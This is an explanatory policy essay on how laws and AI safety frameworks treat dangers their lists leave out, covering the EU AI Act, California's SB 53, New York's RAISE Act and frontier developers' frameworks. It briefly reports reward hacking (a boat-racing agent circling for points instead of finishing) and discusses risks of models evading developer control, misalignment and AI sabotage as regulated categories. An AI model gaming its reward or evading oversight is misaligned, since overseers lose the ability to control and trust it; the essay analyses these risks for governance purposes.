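The model also leaves out who is entitled to decide. In the UK Supreme Court case *AXA General Insurance Limited and others v The Lord Advocate and others* (2011), insurers challenged a Scottish Act that let people claim damages for pleural plaques. These are changes in the lining of the lungs that show past exposure to asbestos but do not themselves lead to fatal disease. The Act reversed a 2007 House of Lords ruling and meant the insurers would have to pay such claims.

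The judges upheld the Act. They said they could review Scottish Acts, but not for being irrational or arbitrary, because it would be wrong to replace the considered judgment of an elected legislature with their own. Lord Hope, quoted in the Law Society of Scotland's *Power and authority*, described the Scottish Parliament's democratic mandate as "beyond question". Voters who dislike what the Parliament does with unlisted matters can choose different members, but nobody outside a company elects its directors, and many of the people its products affect are not its customers.

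A company has a claim to ordinary liberty. In *Regina v Somerset County Council Ex Parte Fewings and Others*, a case about stag hunting, Sir Thomas Bingham considered whether a private owner may do what he likes with his own property. He answered, "Yes, subject to such regulatory and other constraints as the law imposes". This liberty gives lawmakers a reason to justify each restriction, but Bingham's answer leaves Parliament free to limit it, including through a permission list.

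The claim is strongest when an activity affects only the company and customers who have agreed to the risk, and weak when strangers could bear the loss. The model could allow for the claim by requiring the left side to exceed the right by a clear margin before taking unlisted matters away from a company.

The same case would protect developers from an arbitrary regulator. The council had acted as if it were a private landowner, and nobody had shown the councillors the statute that governed their decision. The Independent's *Council hunting ban was unlawful* (1995) reports that, had they considered the statute, they would have had to work out how a ban would benefit the area and what harm would follow without one. One of the three judges dissented because he thought the councillors could treat cruelty as decisive. On the majority's approach, a regulator with a general power to refuse AI models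 would still have to connect each refusal with the purpose of its statute, and could not refuse a model just because it disapproved of it.

### Bargaining power and investment

Economists have studied a similar question about companies that do business with each other. A contract never covers everything, so somebody has to decide the matters it leaves out. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives the example of a publisher who has paid a printer for a fixed number of books and then wants more. The contract does not mention a second print run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to have one. Grossman and Hart argue that when listing every right would cost too much, one party may do better to buy the asset along with every right the contract doesn't mention, which they call the residual rights of control.

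In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) explains the consequences with the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. Ten years into their contract, it turns out that coal with a lot of ash is cheap to mine but expensive to burn. The contract does not mention ash. The mine's owner can supply the bad coal or demand a high price for better coal, and the plant has no other supplier nearby. A plant owner who foresees this may decide not to build next to the mine.

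The plant's owner could avoid the problem by buying the mine, but the mine's manager would then need permission to try new ideas and could lose part of the gains to the new owner, so the manager would have less reason to look for improvements. Residual control therefore gives its holder more bargaining power and a stronger reason to invest, while the other side loses some of both. Grossman and Hart conclude that control should go to the side whose investment matters more, counting only investment that a contract cannot specify.

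*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extended the theory to the people who work with an asset. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. A government without residual control over an AI developer is in much the same position as the customer if its only threat is to cancel its contracts, but a regulator with the power to approve models can refuse one and allow the others.

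Under a prohibition list the developer has the stronger bargaining position. Suppose everyone learned on the first day that the activity in the example was harmful. Waiting for an amendment would cost an expected 20 million pounds without the irreversible loss, or 70 million with it. A government would gain by offering any concession that cost less than this, such as an exemption or a softer rule, if the developer agreed to stop immediately. Unlike the power plant, though, a legislature can change the terms without the other side's agreement. The developer's bargaining power comes from the delay, so it shrinks as *T* gets shorter.

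The theory also explains why a developer would invest more under a prohibition list, because it can build an unlisted product without fearing that an official will delay the release or attach expensive conditions. But the regulator's staff have less reason to learn how to find dangers under such a list, because they can't refuse an unlisted model and can only write to a minister about it.

More investment by the developer is not always good. Hart describes work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny on private prisons, whose contracts cover matters such as food and health care in detail but leave much open about the quality of guards and their use of force. A private operator has too strong an incentive to cut costs, for example by hiring cheap, unqualified guards, but it also has more reason than a public prison to develop better rehabilitation. The three economists concluded that the case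 for private operation is weak for maximum-security prisons, where preventing violence matters most, and good for rubbish collection. An AI developer with residual control likewise has reason to economise on any safety measure that no list requires. Competition may limit this where customers suffer from poor quality, but not where the harm falls on other people.

Residual control can shift from one side to the other. Hart cites research on venture capital, where contracts often give the investor control of the board if the company's earnings or net worth fall below a set level. A law could similarly leave unlisted matters to a developer until some measurable event occurs.

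The theory has limits even for ordinary companies. The basic model assumes that both sides have the same information and can renegotiate without cost, which is plainly untrue of a regulator and a frontier developer. Schmitz, in *Moral Hazard and the Property Rights Approach to the Theory of the Firm*, shows that some central conclusions can reverse when one party can still shirk after the investment, so that giving control to the side that does not invest can produce more investment. The victims of an accident also take no part in the bargaining. The claim that control brings bargaining power seems fairly safe to apply to AI rules, but the advice about who should have control does not.

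One of Grossman and Hart's points does count against permission lists. An owner cannot make a binding promise to intervene only when it is useful, because residual rights cover what nobody could specify in advance. A regulator with a general veto has the same problem. It may intend to refuse only dangerous models, but a developer deciding whether to spend several years on a project cannot rely on that intention.

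### Incomplete instructions to AI systems

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this theory to the relationship between a designer and an AI system, rather than between a regulator and a developer. They compare a contract with a reward function, the score that a system learns to maximise. One system trained to collect points in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. Its designers had left something out of the reward function, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable.

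Laws about developers can have gaps for several reasons. Drafters cannot think of everything, and some things are too hard for them to describe or for a court to check. Gaps can also be deliberate, because someone who knows about a missing case may keep quiet to avoid giving away valuable information. A developer that discovers an unlisted danger in its own model has this reason to keep quiet under a prohibition list. Under a permission list, the regulator can at least refuse approval until the developer answers its questions.

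A partial list can make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of teachers who spend less time on skills that tests do not measure when their pay depends on test scores. If a law rewards a developer for passing tests on five listed risks, the developer's safety staff may neglect a sixth.

People can usually handle gaps in their instructions. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because courts, employers and custom all penalise breaking one. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way to consult these outside norms. A developer is in the worker's position, since negligence law applies even to matters that an AI statute doesn't cover. But the worker is careful partly because someone can collect a penalty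 afterwards, which would be impossible if the loss were large enough.

They also draw on a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the practical ability to do so. A regulator might have the right to refuse a model but depend on the developer for everything it knows about that model. It would then approve many dangerous models, and *m* would be high. But in the economic model behind the distinction, a subordinate investigates less when the boss has both the right to overrule and the knowledge to do it well. A regulator that tests models itself would catch more dangers, but it might also have to require developers to keep looking for them.

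## How does the EU AI Act treat what its lists leave out?

The EU AI Act leaves most unlisted uses of AI to the developer. The main exception is that developers of the most capable general-purpose models must look for large-scale risks, including risks that no list names. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. In July 2026 the EU changed some of the lists and many of the dates.

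Article 5 bans certain practices. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, which carry duties on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Article 51 defines which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and Article 55 sets out what their developers must do about it.

| Part of the Act | Position of an unlisted matter | Who can change the list |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | The developer may go ahead, subject to the Act's other rules | Parliament and the Council, by passing a new law |
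| High-risk uses (Annex III) | The developer has no high-risk duties | The Commission within eight areas; a new area needs a new law |
| Models with systemic risk (Article 51) | The developer has only the basic duties for general-purpose models | The Commission, by designating one model or changing the threshold |
| Systemic risks (Article 55) | The developer must assess any systemic risk, named or not | Nobody needs to, because the duty has no closed list |

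Other EU law, such as the rules on data protection, medical devices and online platforms, can still apply to an unlisted use. But national governments have little room to fill a gap with their own AI laws. One effect of the Act, according to its first recital as printed in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act*, is "preventing Member States from imposing restrictions" on AI systems unless the Act authorises them. It is unclear how far this reaches, and the Act expressly allows national laws that protect workers better. Even so, it limits national governments in a similar way to how Westminster's broad reservations limit the Scottish Parliament.

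### Banned practices

The original eight bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover, for example, social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and AI that manipulates people into behaviour that causes significant harm. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces parts of this one, cannot add a ban by itself. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must both agree to amend the article.

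The European Commission must check each year whether the AI Act's list of banned practices needs changing. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026), set two conditions for proposing a new ban: the practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way that no existing ban covers, and other EU laws must leave a gap.

The Commission found one likely gap, in AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent. The closest entries in Article 5 cover manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The Commission concluded that neither applied, because these systems "do not manipulate children and victims to engage them in harmful behaviour". A person shown in a fake image is harmed without being led to do anything.

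Parliament and the Council closed this gap with two new bans in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the Act, so Parliament and the Council could add the bans to a bill already under way. Even so, the bans apply more than a year after that proposal and two years and four months after the Act entered into force.

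The new bans also show how lawmakers can apply a prohibition to a general-purpose product. They cover any system whose purpose is to make such images, and any system that lacks adequate safeguards if making them is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A general image model can produce almost any picture, so a ban on every model that can produce these images might have removed most image generators from the market. Under the amended Article 5, a developer can sell the model if its safeguards are good enough, so the ban works much like a duty to provide them. Recital 12 in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official print of the same law, gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output.

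The same recital takes most of a page to explain which images count. It excludes cartoonish bodies, medical images and clothes-fitting apps that expose nothing intimate. A precise entry needs many such decisions, and Parliament and the Council had to make all of these for a single kind of harm.

One national government suggested that the Commission also consider banning AI intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing laws, including cybersecurity laws, seemed to cover the risk, and marked the idea for further monitoring. The relevant rules for a frontier developer whose model is good at finding software flaws are therefore mainly those on systemic risk, not Article 5.

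### High-risk uses

A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex I covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the justice system and democratic processes. Entries within an area can be narrow. For example, Annex III covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not motor insurance.

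The test depends on the system's intended purpose "as specified by the provider", according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. "Provider" is the Act's word for the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market. Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that if a company turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants, it can become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the 2026 amendments, the original developer must then supply documents and technical access, unless it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A frontier developer can therefore avoid much of Annex III through its terms of use.

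The European Commission's *Article 6* page describes an exemption from the duties for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies but must record its reasons, register the system and show the record to the authorities if they ask.

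The Commission can add uses to Annex III through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers given to it by a law. Parliament or the Council can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the addition takes effect, whereas a change to the Scottish list needs votes in favour.

*Article 7* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add a use to the list only if it falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already there. The factors the Commission must consider in judging risk include how many people the system could harm, whether they can opt out, whether the harm can be reversed and how much good the system might do. These are close to the quantities in the cost model above. The Commission must also consider whether the use has already caused harm or raised documented concerns, which will usually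 be easier to show for an old product than for a new one.

Adding a use outside the eight areas to the list requires a new law. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission does not have to review the areas themselves until August 2028, and every four years after that.

AI companions and mental-support chatbots may fall outside the Act's lists. The rules on medical devices are likely to apply to a chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression. But the Commission's review found that the same sort of chatbot, if marketed as a wellbeing tool, will usually match no entry in Annex III. The Commission decided to watch these products closely and gather evidence. Even if it later found a serious risk, it could add them to Annex III only by fitting them into an existing area, perhaps essential services.

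The Commission may not be able to use its power under Article 7 yet. The five-year grant of that power began in August 2024, but the Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 7. On a plain reading, the article does not apply until December 2027.

### What the first review missed

The review recommended no additions to Annex III, but this is weak evidence that the list is complete, because of when and how the Commission collected its information.

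Most of the national governments that commented saw no need for changes, but mainly because they had too little experience to judge. The bans had applied for only a few months when the Commission asked, and the high-risk duties had not started. About 20 per cent of the 547 responses to the Commission's public consultation suggested changes to Annex III, and slightly more than 10 per cent suggested new bans. The Commission counted everyone who left those questions blank as satisfied with the lists, so the true level of support is unknown.

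The Commission also reviewed 3,791 incidents from the OECD's monitoring database, which had collected them, mostly from news reports, between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, often because they concerned privacy, copyright or military uses. The Commission examined about 30 per cent in more detail, and a third of these related to areas in Annex III. It found that a "considerable number" belonged to a listed area but did not clearly match any listed use. Many of these were political disinformation campaigns with fake videos and images. The summaries in the database were too short for exact figures.

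The latest of these incidents was almost a year old when the Commission published its review. In the cost model, an annual review can shorten the delay before anyone proposes an amendment only if its information is recent. The Commission said it would pay particular attention to the uses it had marked for monitoring, such as debt collection and tenant screening, and that its next review was due in 2026.

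### Listed uses without duties

For now, it makes little practical difference whether Annex III lists a use. The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a company that sells hiring software, which is listed, has no more high-risk duties than one that sells an unlisted product. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for AI in Annex I products, from August 2027 to August 2028.

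The EU said the reason was that preparations were unfinished. Companies can show that they meet the requirements by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standards bodies. Those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updates. The standards bodies published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

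The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on high-risk classification with practical examples. In May it published a draft for comment, including its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026). In September the Commission still described the guidelines as a draft on its website.

The delay may have a lasting effect, because the Act mostly does not apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches in November 2027 could avoid duties that a competitor launching a month later would have to meet. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

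### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The Commission's draft of April 2021 classified AI systems by their intended purpose and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Since a language model has no single purpose, its developer could sell a model that matched no entry on the high-risk list. The duties for high-risk systems would fall on whoever put the model to a listed use.

In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed to confirm that selling a general-purpose system would not, by itself, bring it under the Act. But France took over the chair and in May 2022 proposed that general-purpose systems should meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers might use them for high-risk purposes. The Council adopted a compromise on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It kept France's idea but left the details to a later Commission rule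 and exempted developers who excluded all high-risk uses in good faith.

Parliament's June 2023 version went further and placed duties directly on the developers of what it called "foundation models", whatever their customers did with them. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and register their models.

In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties, and argued that the risks came from how people applied AI rather than from the technology itself. The following month, negotiators agreed on two sets of binding duties, a basic set for every general-purpose model and a larger one for models with systemic risk. They kept a form of the three governments' idea by letting developers use codes of practice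 to show compliance.

The chapter has applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, as reported in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

### Which models pose systemic risk?

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Exceptions apply to some open-source models. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

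A model falls into this second group if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception.

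The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. As with the Australian phrase "other like services", somebody has to decide what is similar enough. Under the AI Act the Commission decides first, using criteria in an annex. It can designate one unusual model without amending the threshold for every other developer. A company that deliberately trains a model just below 10²⁵ calculations avoids the presumption but can still face designation.

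These duties apply only to models on the EU market, so a developer's internal use can fall outside them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model counts as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that used an unreleased model only to design its next model could argue that neither condition applied.

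### Risks that nobody named

Article 55 requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The Act defines these risks by their scale and their link to very capable models, not by subject. The European Commission describes them as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. The duty can therefore cover a new danger as soon as someone discovers it, without an amendment to the Act.

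The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns this duty into a procedure. Its chapter on safety names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also list other risks the model could create that might be systemic. They start from five broad kinds of harm: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must consider what they know about the model and similar ones, past incidents and near misses, and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They then decide which risks count as systemic, based on factors such as how fast each harm could spread and whether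 it could be reversed. The Code's suggested candidates include major accidents and the concentration of power.

The developer is the first to judge whether an unlisted risk counts. It has to explain its risk assessment in reports to the AI Office, which can disagree. The Commission can demand further information, test the model itself, impose fines and require the developer to reduce a risk. In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

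This is a better default for unforeseen dangers than the one in Article 5 or Annex III, but it depends heavily on the developer's staff. They have to notice a risk and then list it, even though listing it means more work for their employer. If they leave it off, the AI Office may not know enough about the model to object. The four named risks don't have this problem, because a signatory must assess them whatever its staff think.

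The Code therefore also covers who does this work inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. These rules could make it easier to identify who was responsible for a neglected risk, but they can't ensure that anyone thinks of it.

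Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to in 2025. A company that does not sign still has the duty in Article 55 but can choose another way to meet it. The Act originally let the Commission approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, but the Omnibus removed that power. The Code also does not give its signatories a legal presumption that they comply. Only harmonised standards can create that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

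### Objections to the lists

Some critics think the high-risk lists cover too much. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly provided more time.

Supporters of the Act can point to its exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk. The Omnibus also narrowed the rules for products, which now exclude AI that only adds convenience or improves performance, unless a failure would endanger somebody. The EU admitted that the old definition could have covered more systems than the risks justified. But the Omnibus did not change the uses listed in Annex III, so Raposo's criticism is stronger for Annex III than for products.

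The opposite complaint is that the lists miss serious harms, and the sexual deepfakes are good evidence for it. The Commission can add uses only within the eight areas and cannot add bans, although it calls the Act "flexible and future-proof". The Act is most flexible about general-purpose models, where the Commission can designate a model by decision and the duty covers risks the Act does not name.

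Critics of the Act's chapter on general-purpose models say it abandons the principle of regulating AI according to risk. A developer has the same duties whether its model is used to draft a birthday message or to help plan a cyberattack. Parliament's research service says that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". France, Germany and Italy made much the same point in 2023 when they asked for rules on applications only.

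One reply is that some risks do not depend on any listed use, since a person seeking help with a biological weapon would not get it from a product registered for that purpose. Another is that a small firm building on another developer's model usually cannot inspect how it was trained or remove a dangerous ability, so rules on applications would give the firm a duty it could not carry out. The chapter also distinguishes models by risk, applying the heavier duties only to the most capable ones.

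These replies justify rules for models better than they justify the threshold. Training computation is easy to measure before release but is only a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss more of the models that matter. It will also cover more ordinary models as computation gets cheaper. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. In the text in force after the July 2026 amendments, it was still 10²⁵.

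## What is left open when developers write their own lists of dangers?

California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, names a few kinds of disaster and requires the largest developers to plan for them. Each developer decides how capable a model must be to count as dangerous and how to respond if one does. The companies therefore write the detailed lists of dangers themselves and can change them.

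### What California lists

According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It took effect the following January. Like the EU AI Act, it uses training computation to decide whom it covers, but its threshold is ten times as high. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Lawmakers accepted in *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) that smaller companies' models might also pose catastrophic risks one day, and that California might then need another law.

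The Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is foreseeable and material, and if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute materially to the harm by doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or doing something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
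- evading the control of its developer or user

A developer need not plan for harm from information its model repeats if anyone could find it elsewhere in much the same form, harm from lawful federal government activity, or harm from a combination of programs if its model did not materially contribute to that harm. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments also excluded losses in share value.

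Each condition excludes some harms. If a model gave slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people, hundreds might die, but not in a single incident. A model that helped a party rig an election might injure nobody. Other laws could apply in both cases, but SB 53 would not require the developer to plan for either.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors and how it handles risks from internal use. The Act sets no thresholds or safeguards itself. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft said that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", and the final Act kept that approach. Two companies could both comply even if one promised extra safeguards once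 a model can help a chemistry student make a weapon, while the other waited until a model can replace a professional weapons scientist.

A company violates the Act if it breaks its own published framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the company can rewrite the framework without anyone's approval. It must publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons.

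Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. SB 53 therefore covers some unreleased models that the EU AI Act may miss, but it has no equivalent of the EU Code's duty to look for risks that no list names.

### New York and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The version that legislators first passed would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant only mass casualties or huge losses caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model acting without meaningful human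 intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The ban would have missed other dangers, but a developer could not have rewritten it. The amended Act drops the ban and follows California's approach, which relies on disclosure and on frameworks that developers write themselves.

The amendments also define "large" developers by revenue instead of computing costs, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. New York is stricter than California on some points. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

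The most important difference for unlisted dangers may be the regulator. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement powers. A public body could then fill in some of what the legislature left open, without another statute. It is not yet clear whether the department could set thresholds for dangerous models, or would want to.

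No federal statute has displaced either Act. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order cannot override a state law without an Act of Congress or a successful court challenge.

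### Three companies' lists

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks before California required them to. The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main categories | Chemical and biological weapons; misalignment in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
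| A risk outside them | No threshold applies, but a separate document for California covers some further risks | OpenAI may study it as a "research category", without a full set of thresholds | No threshold applies until Google adds one |
| Who can amend the list | The company's leadership and board | The company's leadership, with oversight by a board committee | The company, through its internal review bodies |
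| Changes since the start of 2025 | Added misalignment; dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the weapons thresholds | Dropped persuasion; moved nuclear and radiological risks to research | Added harmful manipulation |

"Misalignment" here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to its ordinary usage rules. Five months later Google added harmful manipulation to its own list. Both companies had access to much the same public research, so they probably chose differently because they disagree about what a safety framework is for. SB 53 allows both choices because manipulation is not on the state's list.

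Under OpenAI's framework, the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, far above California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The measurability condition is harder to defend. It stops the company from setting thresholds it cannot test, but it can also keep a serious danger off the main list because nobody has found a way to measure it.

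Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "a voluntary framework" on its web page about the policy. In December 2025 the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California, which covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. The legal duty to follow a framework probably applies to the California document. If so, Anthropic could break a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy without violating that duty.

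### AI that speeds up AI research

All three companies chose to list the automation of AI research, although California does not. Faster research injures nobody by itself, but it could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared safeguards. Anthropic's version of this category has had the most outside scrutiny.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling.

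A doubling of progress is a demanding test, because research also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves would have to work. Part of the progress in AI comes from training models with more computation, which AI assistance does not directly speed up. For overall progress to double, improvements in methods would therefore have to come perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour:

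speed of discovery ∝ √(labour)

A speed-up of two to three times then needs four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a threshold based on researchers' productivity would have been reached much earlier than one based on progress, and Anthropic chose which to use.

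METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on this category. It reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In its published summary, METR (2026) objected to a small staff survey, whose results Anthropic had misreported by counting a missing answer as a "no".

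The August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. The public statement was true, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but says that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

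METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

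Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The motive is reasonable, since the details could speed up the research that the threshold is about. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement of evidence that METR cannot show.

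Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, announced its conclusion in a document for investors. On 2 November it said in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day it said that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", and not on what it had observed from current models. The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

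Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, had already argued that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. So even a numerical threshold left months of doubt, because the number depends on which models and tests one counts. In another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

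### Removing the promise to pause

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for more monitoring and research, but it does not require the company to stop anything. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats from staff or the models. It also plans more security research, systematic tests for misalignment and risk reports with outside review.

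The policy went further from 2023 until February 2026, when Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version removed this as a unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry. Zinner quotes the policy on those stricter measures: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

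Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026, Anthropic was much more likely to have to give something up to keep that promise.

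Nobody can say whether the old policy would have forced a pause in November, because that would have depended on the state of Anthropic's safeguards. But the episode shows that Anthropic could remove its own restriction, and it did so before the acceleration that might have tested the restriction became public. A restriction of this kind is closer to a statement of intent than to an entry on a reserved list, because the Scottish Parliament cannot delete such an entry unless Westminster also agrees.

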